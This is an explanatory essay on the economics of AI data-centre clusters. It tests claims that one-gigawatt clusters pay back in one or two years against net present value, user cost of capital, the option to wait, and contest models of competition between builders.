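# Does fast payback on AI computing clusters justify building more?

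## The payback argument and who makes it

An AI computing cluster is a large set of specialised chips that work together to train AI models or run them for paying customers, housed in buildings with their own power supply and cooling. Chip makers, cloud companies, investors and analysts often say that such a cluster earns back its cost in one or two years, and that companies should therefore keep building. A great deal of investment depends on whether the second claim follows from the first. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects about $10.3tn of investment in American AI data centres between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.6% of the country's output a year, a larger share than the canal, railway or electrification booms took. Five companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were on course to spend more than $800bn on long-lived assets in 2026, which would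 exceed the cash from their operations for the first time.

### Huang's sum

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in Berlin on 21 October 2026 that a data centre drawing one gigawatt (a billion watts, the industry's usual unit of size) costs about $50bn and brings in about $40bn a year. He was speaking to some 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists, according to *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (McHugh, 2026).

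According to Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product*, Huang's point was that a cluster which opens a quarter late forgoes about $10bn. Nvidia had a remedy to sell, a prefabricated pod that it says cuts installation at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. The $40bn was a working assumption, and the China Securities Journal treated it as one in *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (中国证券报, 2026). The investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, also quoted Huang's looser estimate of "tens of billion dollars per year".

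Dividing the cluster's cost by its yearly revenue of $40bn gives 15 months. A payback period is the time a project takes to recover its cost from net cash receipts, without discounting later receipts. The 15-month figure uses revenue instead, so it is the payback period only if the cluster costs nothing to run.

The $50bn is a full price, covering the site, electricity supply, construction, computing and storage equipment, and cooling, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors takes the gigawatt as facility power, meaning everything the site draws, and only part of that reaches the computers. At IREN, a company that rents out AI chips, the site draws 1.6 watts for each watt of computing equipment. At that ratio, Huang's gigawatt would run about 625 megawatts of machines. Many published prices are per megawatt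 of IT power, the part that reaches the machines, so they look higher than Huang's figures for the same cluster.

Huang also has a commercial interest in the argument, because Nvidia sells the chips. *I am giving you money!* (Basu, 2026) described a tour of Europe on which Huang announced stakes in one start-up after another, at a time when investors were asking how much of the demand for Nvidia's chips depends on Nvidia financing its customers. The shares and bonds of CoreWeave, an Nvidia-backed company that borrows to buy those chips, had just plunged. The arithmetic could still be right, but the $40bn should be checked against what buyers have agreed to pay. Cape Fear Advisors found that the figure matches rents on contracts of three to six months, and that rents on five-year contracts are less than half as high.

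### Sacks's version, and the reply

The argument is older than the Berlin speech. Data Center Dynamics reported that in 2024 OpenAI pitched the White House a five-gigawatt data centre that could cost $100bn and bring in $40bn a year, making the cost equal to two and a half years of revenue. Huang now assumes the same annual revenue from one gigawatt.

The public dispute began with a post by David Sacks, a technology investor who was then advising the White House on AI. *AI Capex & Datacenters*, an anonymous research wiki compiled in May 2026, paraphrases the post. Another page of the wiki, *Yield-on-cost vs. payback*, dates it to October 2025. In the wiki's paraphrase, Sacks argues that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $50bn to build, brings in $25–30bn a year from businesses and uses $1–2bn of electricity a year, so it pays for itself in about two years and the boom is real.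 The arithmetic is right, since revenue less electricity leaves $23–29bn a year, which repays $50bn in 21 to 26 months.

Someone whom the wiki also only paraphrases and does not name replied that Sacks had used gross revenue. They calculated that subtracting staff, maintenance, taxes and insurance as well leaves a yearly income of about 10% of the cost, so payback takes ten years. They added that large data-centre developers plan on roughly that return.

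Revenue is not profit, but the wiki's figures for the reply do not give a 10% yield. Subtracting running costs of $3–5bn from revenue of $25–30bn leaves at least $20bn, not the $5bn of income the wiki lists. That is a yield of at least 40% and a payback period of at most two and a half years, so ordinary running costs cannot extend the payback period from two years to ten.

The 10% figure applies to data-centre landlords. One of them, Digital Realty, expects to earn 11.9% a year on the projects it has under construction. It builds the shell, power and cooling systems, which account for perhaps $20–27bn of the $50bn, and leases them for ten to fifteen years to tenants who bring their own chips. Sacks was counting both the building and the chips, along with the much larger revenue that chips earn.

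A better objection concerns how long that revenue lasts. Accountants record depreciation, the loss of an asset's value as it ages, by spreading a chip's cost evenly over its useful life, the number of years they expect the company to use it. The number they choose greatly affects reported profit. *Yield-on-cost vs. payback* puts the cost of the chips in a gigawatt at $25–30bn, which is $4–5bn a year over six years or $8–10bn a year over three. After subtracting three-year depreciation and all running costs, about $15.5bn of Sacks's revenue remains, or 31% of the outlay.

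The wiki then converts the 31% into a payback period of three to four years, which counts the chips twice, once as money to recover and again as a yearly charge. A payback period also leaves out what the cluster earns after it has paid for itself, which depends on depreciation. A cluster that repays in two years and runs profitably for five more has the same payback period as one whose chips are nearly worthless in month 25. *GTC 2026 recap* (2026), a commentary on Nvidia's March conference, made a similar objection to using revenue per gigawatt as a measure. It cited an analysis in which the computing a chip provides loses 70–80% of its value in two years, so very high revenue in the first year may not last.

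By the summer of 2026 the claims had grown bolder. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data and models of the industry, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) expected SpaceX to recover its spending in less than a year. They expected the company, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to rent out computing at $30–50m per megawatt a year. At their own figure of $50bn a gigawatt, those rents would take 12 to 20 months to cover the cost, so payback in less than a year requires a cheaper build. Musk's own target, in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*, was ten gigawatts and up to $500bn of revenue by the end of 2027. Not everyone who builds clusters is as optimistic. In In Practise's *AWS, Nebius, & AI Data Center ROIC*, a former Amazon executive said a gigawatt costs $30bn to build and brings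 in $6–7bn of revenue a year, which means payback takes more than four years even before running costs.

### Who pays whom

Some of this disagreement comes from people looking at different points in a chain of payments. A large cluster holds tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), power-hungry chips that run continuous calculations (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32bn and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

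AI clusters do two jobs, training models and serving them. In training, the machines pass large amounts of text and other data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Nobody outside the company pays for that work while it is going on. In serving, which the industry calls inference, the finished model answers requests, and customers pay by subscription or by the token, a small piece of text used as the billing unit. A cluster that spends half its time on training can earn money from customers only in the other half, although a landlord or cloud company renting it out collects the same rent either way.

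A software company that uses a model to write code pays a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the most capable models. The lab rents computing clusters from their owner, which may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft or Amazon) or a neocloud (a newer company, such as CoreWeave or IREN, whose main business is renting out AI chips). The owner pays Nvidia, its own lenders, the builders and the power company. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so the chip maker and its suppliers receive a large part of the spending.

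Revenue per gigawatt depends heavily on whose sales in this chain one counts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that a lab can rent a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips for about $12bn a year, at $3 per GPU per hour, and sell more than $100bn of model output from it. The $100bn figure comes from a simulation of chips serving coding requests at public prices, and it leaves out what the lab spent on training. The lab pays its rent out of these sales, so the two figures cannot be added together. Huang spoke only of "revenue generation that comes out of that infrastructure", which could mean the rent, the sales or something in between.

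The meaning of "payback" depends on whose revenue is counted. Nvidia gets its money when it sells the chips, whether or not the cluster ever repays its owner, except where Nvidia has invested in the buyer or lent to it. A landlord with a yield of 11.9% needs a little over eight years to recover its investment and relies on long leases to do so.

For the owner of the chips, payback is literal, and it depends most on utilisation, the share of the cluster's capacity that does paid or useful work. At Huang's prices, a cluster that earns $40bn a year when fully sold earns $20bn when half of it is idle, while most of its costs don't change. A hyperscaler that runs its own products on its own chips collects no rent, so it can say the cluster has paid for itself only if it assigns a price to its own use. *Yield-on-cost vs. payback* points out that using the market rent as that price is a strong assumption.

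A lab that rents a cluster has no purchase to pay back. Its sales need to exceed the rent by enough to cover training and staff. It may also be able to leave. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic and Google can end their contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period. The owner bears the risk that the lab leaves, and in exchange may take much of the profit. In the podcast *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*, the investor Gavin Baker cited an analysis in which xAI's rental deal with Google makes more operating profit per gigawatt than OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google do. Every other party's payback depends on the software company at the end of the chain continuing to find the code worth the bill.

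### From payback to "build more"

The argument also depends on the cost of capital, which is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for the risk they take. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of its filings, IREN pays about 7% on money it borrowed to serve Microsoft and 9% on money for customers with weaker credit. At 9%, a $50bn cluster has to earn $4.5bn a year to provide that return, on top of repaying the original $50bn.

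Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Recent clusters earned back their cost in one or two years.
2. The next cluster will sell its capacity at similar prices and similar utilisation, for long enough to return its cost and the cost of capital.
3. The money has no better use, and that includes waiting to build later with better chips.
4. Therefore companies should build the next cluster.

Huang's and Sacks's figures cover prices and costs at one moment. They don't cover how long the returns will last or what else the money could be spent on, so a short payback period does not by itself show that a project is worth more than it costs. Showing that requires the present-value calculation in the next section.

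People also draw three conclusions from the argument. One is that existing clusters have paid for themselves. Contracts and company accounts can in principle settle this for each cluster.

Another claim is that the next cluster will pay for itself. Fast payback on existing clusters is evidence both for and against this. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute the highest rents to scarcity, because the few sellers who can offer a large cluster within months can charge a premium. New construction erodes that premium. Microsoft alone contracted for more than ten gigawatts in roughly the first seven months of 2026, much of it due in late 2027 and 2028, when the owner of a cluster begun now would also be looking for customers.

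The third conclusion is that the industry as a whole should expand. A single company can profit by taking customers from a rival, but the industry needs total spending on AI to grow with capacity, at prices that still cover costs when all the new clusters are open. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) forecasts cumulative totals of nearly $4tn in capital spending and just under $2tn in AI revenue by 2030, with operators and model builders taking a decade or more to break even.

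Sacks was writing about one cluster, so that forecast does not refute him. If an industry spent $1bn in its first year and doubled its spending each year, and each cluster returned half its cost every year, starting the year after it was built, every cluster would pay back in two years. But after four years the industry would have spent $15bn and taken in $5.5bn. That shortfall would be harmless if the later clusters earned the same return as the earlier ones and ruinous if they did not, but the totals in the fourth year would be the same in both cases.

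## How to value one more cluster

A company deciding whether to build another cluster has to weigh its cost today against receipts over several years. Money received later is worth less because the company can't invest it until it arrives. At 10% a year, $10bn grows to $11bn in a year, so $11bn due in a year is worth $10bn now. Net present value (NPV) is the sum of all future net receipts, each discounted at the cost of capital, minus the cost of the project. *How Do CFOs Make Capital Budgeting and Capital Structure Decisions?* (Graham and Harvey, 2002) gives the textbook rule that a company should take a project if its NPV is zero or positive and otherwise reject it.

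### Net present value of a cluster

For a cluster, the formula is:

NPV = −C + Σ [uKp(1 − g)ᵗ⁻¹ − m] / (1 + r)ᵗ

The sum runs over each year t of the cluster's life, from 1 to T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of the cluster | $50bn |
| K | Capacity, in facility power | 1,000 megawatts |
| u | Utilisation | 100% |
| p | First-year price of a megawatt-year | $40m |
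| g | Yearly fall in price | 0% or 40% |
| m | Running cost per year | $4bn |
| T | Life | 5 years |
| r | Discount rate | 10% |

The cost and first-year revenue are Huang's, and the other values are round assumptions. For simplicity, the example assumes receipts arrive at the end of each year and ignores tax and resale value. Huang's $40bn a year is capacity times utilisation times price in a single year. The formula separates these factors because they can change independently. For example, a cluster can stay full while the price of its computing halves.

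If prices stay flat, the cluster earns $36bn a year after running costs and pays for itself in 1.4 years. Five years of those earnings are worth $136bn today, so the NPV is about $86bn.

If prices instead fall by 40% a year, revenue drops from $40bn in the first year to $24bn in the second and about $5bn in the fifth. Net receipts are $36bn, $20bn, $10.4bn, $4.6bn and $1.2bn, which together are worth $61bn today, so the NPV is about $11bn. The cluster still pays back in about 1.7 years. The price decline lengthens the payback period by less than four months but cuts the NPV by seven-eighths.

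With prices falling at that rate, whether the project is worth doing depends on utilisation. The company has to sell about 86% of its capacity to break even, and at 80% the NPV is −$4bn. The discount rate matters less because most of the money comes early. Raising it from 10% to 15% cuts the NPV from $11bn to $6.5bn. Running the cluster for a sixth year would add nothing, since it would cost $4bn and bring in $3.1bn. But if prices stayed flat, chips that lasted three years instead of five would cut the NPV from $86bn to about $40bn.

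### What payback leaves out, and why firms use it

If prices fall by 50% a year, the cluster still pays back its cost in 1.9 years. A company with a two-year payback limit would accept it, yet its NPV is only about +$1bn. The payback rule gives the same answer for this cluster as for one that goes on earning $36bn a year.

Payback also counts a dollar received in the second year as equal to a dollar today. Some firms correct for this by discounting the receipts first, which lengthens the payback period from 1.7 to 2.1 years in the case of a 40% fall. Graham and Harvey found that few companies do this. Payback doesn't account for risk either. A cluster with a customer signed for five years has the same payback period as one with a customer signed for six months if both rent for the same price.

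Finance chiefs know all this, but many still use payback. Of the 392 whom Graham and Harvey surveyed, 74.9% always or almost always used NPV, 75.7% used the internal rate of return, and 56.7% used payback. The internal rate of return is the discount rate at which a project's NPV is zero, about 24% for the cluster with prices falling 40% a year. Firms were still using payback twenty years later. Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, reports that 77% of large American firms and 40% of small ones always or almost always use NPV, and that small firms rely on payback far more.

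Some companies use payback because it is simple or because their managers lack training. A better reason is that a company short of capital may fail before a slow project pays back, however high the project's NPV. A neocloud with loans to service could reasonably use payback for this reason. However, Graham and Harvey looked for signs that financially constrained firms use payback more and found no direct evidence of it.

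Uncertainty about later years is a better defence of the payback rule. American finance chiefs told Graham in 2018 that their plans were reliable only two years ahead, down from about three years in 2013. In the Association for Financial Professionals' *Survey* (2020), finance departments facing volatile product lifecycles were shortening the period they covered in cash-flow analysis. If nobody can forecast the price of computing in year four, a rule that ignores year four at least avoids relying on a guess.

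The payback period starts when the cluster opens. If a cluster takes two years to build, it starts earning revenue at about the limit of how far ahead finance chiefs trust forecasts. Its first-year revenue, on which the payback calculation depends, is then as much of a guess as the third-year revenue of a cluster that opens today.

Forecasts also tend to be too narrow. Graham asked finance chiefs for a level of revenue growth that their firm had only a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and 28% of the American firms fell below it. He also recounts how an investment banker worked with energy companies that took $80 a barrel as their worst case when oil was at $100. After weeks of argument, the banker got them to consider $70. The price soon fell well below that and stayed there for years.

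Many firms protect themselves by requiring a return above their cost of capital. In Graham's survey, the average hurdle rate, the lowest return a firm will accept, was 15%, against an average cost of capital of 9%. But most organisations in the Association for Financial Professionals' *AFP Survey Finds 1 in 2 Organizations Adjust Hurdle Rates* (2026) used their calculated cost of capital as the hurdle. For a cluster, a higher hurdle is weak protection against a fall in prices. The example cluster clears a 15% hurdle if prices fall by 40% a year, but misses even a 10% hurdle if they fall by 60%.

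### The next cluster is not the last one

If an identical $50bn cluster opens a year later, when the price of computing has already fallen by 40%, its first-year revenue is $24bn. Over four years it earns $36bn after running costs. In the fifth year its revenue no longer covers its running costs, so the owner switches it off. It never earns back the $50bn, and its NPV is about −$19bn.

The two clusters earn the same amount in every calendar year when both are running, but the later one started after the year that brought in $36bn. The table shows how the gap between them grows as prices fall faster. Each NPV is measured on the date the company pays for that cluster, and the company shuts a cluster down once its revenue drops below its running cost.

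| Yearly fall in price | Opens now: payback | Opens now: NPV | Opens in a year: payback | Opens in a year: NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4 years | +$86bn | 1.4 years | +$86bn |
| 20% | 1.5 years | +$41bn | 2.0 years | +$20bn |
| 40% | 1.7 years | +$11bn | Never | −$19bn |
| 50% | 1.9 years | +$1bn | Never | −$30bn |
| 60% | 2.8 years | −$6bn | Never | −$37bn |

Past payback is an average over clusters already built. The decision to build another depends on the marginal return, meaning what the next cluster adds, which can be negative even when the average return is positive. In the 40% case, a company that owned both clusters would spend $100bn and take in $108bn. Its accounts would show that the clusters had paid for themselves on average, although the second recovered only $36bn of its $50bn cost.

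This result assumes that the new cluster is identical to the old one. A company building a year later would buy newer chips, and if those did 67% more work for the same money, its revenue would be back at $40bn and its NPV at +$11bn. The value of a new cluster therefore depends on why the price fell. If better chips made computing cheaper, owners of old clusters lose revenue, but the builder of a new one may not. If too many clusters are competing for the same customers, both lose revenue. A 40% fall in the price of an hour on a given chip could have either cause.

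Delay has the same effect as opening late, and it's worse if the company has already paid. If it spends the $50bn today and the cluster opens a year behind schedule, the NPV is about −$22bn instead of +$11bn. Huang's warning that a lost quarter costs $10bn was about gross revenue. With flat prices, a quarter's delay costs only about $3bn in present value, because the machines can still run for five years once they start and the owner receives the same money three months later. The cost does reach about $10bn, nearly the whole NPV of the project, if prices fall steadily by 40% a year, which is the assumption that most weakens the case for building the next cluster.

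### How much a cluster has to earn

The calculation also works in reverse, giving the amount a cluster must earn each year to break even at a given cost. This amount is the user cost of capital, and the economist Dale Jorgenson built his theory of investment on it. In *The Theory of Investment Behavior* (Jorgenson 1967), the firm chooses the plan that maximises its present value, and the price of equipment and the interest rate affect its demand for capital only through user cost.

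The formula follows from imagining a firm that buys a machine, uses it for a year and sells it. Let the machine cost P, lose a fraction δ of its value in the year, and earn c. The firm breaks even if the earnings plus the resale price, discounted by a year, equal what it paid:

P = [c + (1 − δ)P] / (1 + r), so c = (r + δ)P

The machine has to earn enough to cover both its loss of value and the required return on its price. The formula applies as written when the price of new machines is steady. If that price is falling, the old machine's resale value falls with it, and δ has to include the extra loss.

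The illustrative cluster works at full capacity for five years and is then worth nothing, so the value it loses differs from year to year. The equal yearly sum that repays $50bn over five years at 10% is $13.2bn. In the first year, $5bn of that is the return on the $50bn and $8.2bn covers the loss of value. At the start of the fifth year the cluster is worth only $12bn, so the return is $1.2bn and the other $12bn covers the loss of value. Adding $4bn of yearly running costs brings the revenue needed to about $17bn a year. A cluster earning that amount has a payback period of 3.8 years and an NPV of zero.

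Buildings last longer than chips, which lowers the revenue the company needs. If a third of the cost goes on buildings that last 20 years, it needs only about $15bn a year. If the chips also last three years instead of five, the figure rises to about $19bn.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose a similar test for AI spending: yearly revenue should cover the cluster's cost divided by its useful life, plus running costs, plus the cost of capital on the money still invested. In the example, these are $10bn, $4bn and $5bn in the first year, for a total of $19bn. The cost of capital shrinks as the company recovers its money, so the required revenue falls to $15bn by the fifth year and averages the same $17bn. Wang and Chen warn that the result depends on assumptions about useful life, utilisation and pricing that may prove too generous.

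Investors may also want more than 10%. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year and that investors require a 15% return after inflation, from a published range of 10–25%. If a whole $50bn cluster lost value at that rate, it would have to earn $20bn in its first year before running costs, or $17.5bn to $25bn across the range of required returns. They then assume that the last dollar companies invest has an NPV of zero, and calculate that productivity in the AI sector must have risen about 2.7-fold to justify the spending of 2024 to 2027. With a smaller rise, the investments would have a negative NPV. The calculation can't be evidence that the spending pays off, because it assumes that companies have judged correctly.

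All these break-even figures are well below Huang's $40bn. Falling prices explain part of the difference. If prices drop by 40% a year, a cluster has to earn $34bn in its first year to break even over its life, and its payback period is then 2.4 years. A payback period of around two years may therefore mean large profits or none, depending on what happens to prices afterwards.

That explanation is unlikely when the payback period is less than a year. The cluster's net receipts in one year then exceed its entire cost, which is about four times the user cost in the example. This could be a normal return only if the machines were almost worthless a year later. Otherwise, the earnings above user cost are scarcity rent, which lasts only until new supply can arrive. Prices in long contracts also suggest scarcity rent. Cape Fear Advisors found that contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter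 and just under half of the $40bn, a range that includes the $17bn needed to break even.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) describes an industry in this position. A firm can earn temporary rents because others need time to gear up, and the value of the opportunity drifts towards zero as they enter. Scarcity rent is a good reason to open a cluster for a company that can do it this month. A company whose cluster will open in two years has to forecast how much of that rent will be left, which depends mainly on how much its rivals are building.

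### The option to wait

McDonald and Siegel pointed out that Jorgenson's rule depends on the firm being able to sell its machine at the end of the year, and that many projects can't be undone. When a company can't get its money back but can postpone the decision, building now means giving up the chance to learn more first. That chance has value, and a positive NPV may be too small to make up for losing it.

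Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate, building now has an NPV of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the NPV is $386. Waiting is better because the firm avoids owning the factory if the price falls, even though building now would make money on average. If the factory cost less than $642, building now would be better, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the value of knowing the price.

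Selling the widgets in advance doesn't remove the case for waiting. A firm that fixed its price on a futures market would lock in the $300 but still do worse than one that waited. The case is different if a customer will sign today but not next year, because the firm would lose the sale by waiting.

The same test applies to the cluster. Suppose a company thinks prices are equally likely to stay flat or fall by 60% a year. Building now has an NPV of +$86bn if prices stay flat and −$6bn if they fall, an average of about $40bn. Waiting a year and building only if prices hold is worth about $39bn, so building now is slightly better. If the bad case is instead a fall of 70% a year, building now still has an average NPV of +$38bn on a $50bn project, but waiting is worth more. The option to wait has value only because the company would regret having built in the bad case. If the worst it feared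 was a fall of 40% a year, it would make money either way and gain nothing by waiting.

McDonald and Siegel solved the problem for a project whose value V changes at random, growing at an average rate a with a variance of σ² a year. The company should build only when V reaches a threshold above the cost:

V* = C × b / (b − 1), where b is the positive solution of ½σ²b(b − 1) + ab = r

With no growth, a 2% interest rate and a variance of 0.02 (a standard deviation of 14% a year), b is 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. The plain NPV rule is correct only if the project's future value is certain or is falling infinitely fast.

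The case for waiting is weaker when a project's value is falling rapidly. For a project worth exactly its cost, McDonald and Siegel value the right to build later at 25 cents per dollar of cost if the project's value is not expected to change, and at 6.3 cents if it is falling by 5% a year. In the second case, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.2 times the cost. Their model also allows for the value suddenly dropping to zero, as it might if another company brought out a much better product. A greater chance of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate, and it lowers the threshold for investors who don't mind risk.

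An AI cluster is an extreme case. When prices fall by 40% a year, the receipts from an identical new cluster are worth $61bn if it opens now and $31bn if it opens in a year. Assuming a standard deviation of 50% a year, which is a guess, the formula gives a threshold of about $59bn. The receipts from opening now are just above that, so the company should build, but an NPV of $5bn would have been too low. The option to wait is therefore a serious objection to building when the margin is thin, but a weak one when the cluster can open immediately during a shortage. It is a stronger objection when the cluster takes years to build, because a company that commits now earns no scarcity rent during construction and can't respond to news about what prices will be when the cluster opens.

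Pindyck also accepted that some firms may lose an opportunity if they wait. A lease or patent may expire, or a competitor may enter a market that has room for only one firm. People often argue for building early to pre-empt competitors, but the strength of that argument depends on what those competitors would do.

### Phased building, resale and other benefits

A company can commit the $50bn in stages. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, studied projects that take time to build, earn nothing until they are finished and let the firm adjust its spending as news arrives. An NPV calculation that fixes the spending plan in advance is a poor guide to such projects. A data-centre developer can secure land and power first, then put up the building and order the chips last, and it can stop along the way if demand weakens.

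How much phasing saves depends on how much the company has already spent. Take the cluster that opens a year late, with receipts worth $31bn. If the building has cost $17bn and the chips will cost $33bn, the company should leave the building empty, assuming it has no other use, and lose $17bn instead of $19bn. If the building has cost $20bn and the chips will cost $30bn, the company should buy the chips, because spending another $30bn brings in $31bn. It still loses $19bn overall, but stopping would lose $20bn. Phasing is therefore most useful early, when the company has paid only for land and power. Later on, a company may keep building only because stopping would lose more money.

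Chips have other buyers, so investment in a cluster may not be fully irreversible. Resale protects a company that can't find customers when others can, but it gives much less protection against a fall in the price of computing everywhere. Pindyck noted that a steel company can sell a plant to another steel company, but when demand for steel falls, the plant's value falls too, so the sale gains the company little. Computers can move between industries, he added, but even new ones resell for well below their purchase price. Tens of thousands of AI chips would have to go mostly to other AI companies, which makes a cluster closer to the steel plant. In the example, a buyer who shared the owner's forecast would pay $31bn for the cluster after its first year, the same amount the owner would earn by keeping it.

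The last reply is that a cluster may be worth more to its owner than the revenue it brings in. A cloud company without enough AI capacity may lose customers who also buy storage and databases, and a frontier lab may need the cluster to train a model it will sell for years. Wang and Chen call the cloud companies' spending partly defensive for this reason, but add that it can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little.

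NPV can include these benefits if the company counts only profit it would lose by not building. To justify the cluster that opens a year late, the benefits would have to be worth $19bn today, or about $5bn a year for five years. That is not an absurd amount for a company with a large cloud business, but somebody has to estimate it. Graham's finance chiefs said that NPV is often used to justify decisions made on strategic grounds. The company can also count the benefit only once, so if one new cluster is enough to keep its cloud customers, other profits have to justify a second.

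## What competition between builders does to returns

When a cluster earns far more than its user cost, other companies have a reason to build their own. Their new capacity lowers the price of computing, and building stays profitable until a new cluster earns only enough to cover its user cost and running costs, about $17bn a year for the illustrative one-gigawatt cluster.

How much building this takes depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%. To bring the price down from $40m per megawatt-year to $17m, capacity has to grow about 1.5-fold if the elasticity is 0.5, 2.4-fold if it is 1, and 5.5-fold if it is 2. These figures assume that demand doesn't grow in the meantime. If buyers want twice as much computing each year at any given price, capacity can double every year without lowering the price.

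Shortages slow the response. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, describes growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. Wang and Chen add permits, water, land, local opposition and queues for grid connections.

These obstacles keep the price above user cost, but the cluster's builder may not get the difference. If chips are the scarce input, the chip maker can charge more. The illustrative cluster has an NPV of $86bn at flat prices, so its builder would still break even if the chips cost $86bn more. The owner of a site with a grid connection can raise the rent for the same reason.

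Shortages can also make a later glut worse. The BIS warns that firms respond to shortages by locking in future capacity through long contracts, which add to their losses if demand is lower than expected.

### Whose revenue the next cluster earns

Suppose 20 identical one-gigawatt clusters each earn $40bn a year, and a company opens a 21st. Capacity rises by 5% and the price of computing falls. The table shows yearly revenue.

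| Price elasticity of demand | New cluster earns | Owners of the other 20 lose | Change in industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $39.0bn | $19.3bn | +$19.8bn |
| 1 | $38.1bn | $38.1bn | $0 |
| 0.5 | $36.3bn | $74.4bn | −$38.1bn |

With an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total as before, so everything the new cluster earns comes from other owners, which economists call business stealing. In all three cases, the new cluster earns more than twice the $17bn it needs. A company that already owned four of the 20 clusters would lose some revenue on those four, but with an elasticity of 1 it would still gain $30.5bn a year. A company that owned all 20 would profit from building the 21st only with an elasticity of 2, and then only slightly.

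So the next cluster can be very profitable for its owner even if the industry as a whole gains nothing from it. The public still gains, because the revenue other owners lose is money their customers save. Buyers value the extra computing at $38bn a year or more, and it costs $17bn to provide. Forecasts of an AI glut often confuse over-investment from the industry's point of view with over-investment from society's.

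### A race for a fixed prize

Companies that rent out similar chips compete mainly on price. Frontier labs and hyperscalers may also be competing for a lasting position at the top of the market. Economists model this as a contest in which every competitor pays but only one or a few win.

Suppose five firms compete for a prize worth $1,000bn, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends x, all five together spend X and the prize is V, then:

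Expected gain = V × x/X − x

A firm should keep spending until another dollar raises its expected prize by only a dollar. With n equal firms competing for a prize worth V, that happens when each spends V(n − 1)/n². For five firms and a $1tn prize, that is $160bn each, or $800bn in total. Each firm's 20% chance at the prize is worth $200bn, so it expects to gain $40bn after subtracting its spending.

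No firm can do better by changing its plan if the others keep theirs. If one cuts its spending to $100bn, its chance of winning drops to 13.5% and its expected gain to $35bn. If it withdraws, it gains nothing. Raising its spending to $200bn doesn't help either, because its expected gain is then $38bn.

All five firms would be better off if they each halved their spending to $80bn. Each would still have a 20% chance of winning and would expect to gain $120bn. But if four firms kept to $80bn, the fifth could spend $246bn, have a 43% chance of winning and expect to gain $189bn.

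The industry spends $800bn and gets back $1,000bn, an average return of 25%. But the last dollar each firm spends only moves a dollar of expected prize from its rivals to itself. One firm ends up gaining $840bn, and the other four lose $160bn each. With ten firms instead of five, total spending would be $900bn and each firm would expect to gain only $10bn.

The outcome is harsher if the biggest spender is certain to win, which makes the contest an all-pay auction. No fixed plan is then stable. If rivals knew a firm would spend $300bn, one of them could spend slightly more and take the prize, leaving the first firm worse off than if it had stayed out. In the standard solution for equal firms, each chooses its spending at random and spends $200bn on average. Average total spending equals the prize, so expected profit is zero. Each firm spends less than $63bn half the time but occasionally spends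 almost the full $1,000bn, and total spending can exceed the prize.

Money probably has less influence than that in AI, where research skill and luck also matter. If each firm's chance of winning were proportional to the square root of its spending, each of the five would spend $80bn and expect to gain $120bn. Firms therefore use up more of the prize when spending has more influence on who wins.

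### The BIS model of the AI race

In the five-firm contest, all the spending is wasted for the industry as a whole, because the prize is the same size whatever the firms do. A realistic model has to let investment produce something. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models the AI boom as a contest over time for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. Each firm's spending improves its own position at its rivals' expense, so together the firms invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

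Firms in the model can get a head start by investing before they know how productive the technology will be. They pay for some of this with debt and with circular stakes, in which a supplier invests in a customer that has agreed to buy from it. The boom can last only if the technology proves highly productive. If it doesn't, firms have to sell specialised hardware when few others want it, and those with more debt lose more. Investing early therefore makes a bust more likely, and the bust is deeper after a larger boom.

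Suppose every firm in the five-firm contest expects to recover half of its spending by reselling or reusing its chips. Each dollar spent then has a net cost of only 50 cents, so each firm spends $320bn instead of $160bn and still expects to gain $40bn. If they all have to sell at once and recover only a quarter of their spending, they lose an average of $40bn each.

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, which *The AI investment race* calls conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, and about three times if demand is less elastic. If the industry spent $3tn, the efficient amount would be about $2tn in the first case and $1tn in the second. When demand is less elastic, extra capacity brings in little new revenue and mostly lowers the price for everyone, as the table above shows.

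The BIS used the same model to calculate the sector's net surplus, meaning revenue minus capital spending and debt service, at different levels of committed spending between 2025 and 2030. It considered one scenario in which AI earns its full expected revenue and another in which productivity is half as high and some of the financing unwinds. The surplus shrinks as competition drives up spending, and it can turn negative in the second scenario. The highest spending levels it considered exceed the $3–4tn that Huang has projected for 2030.

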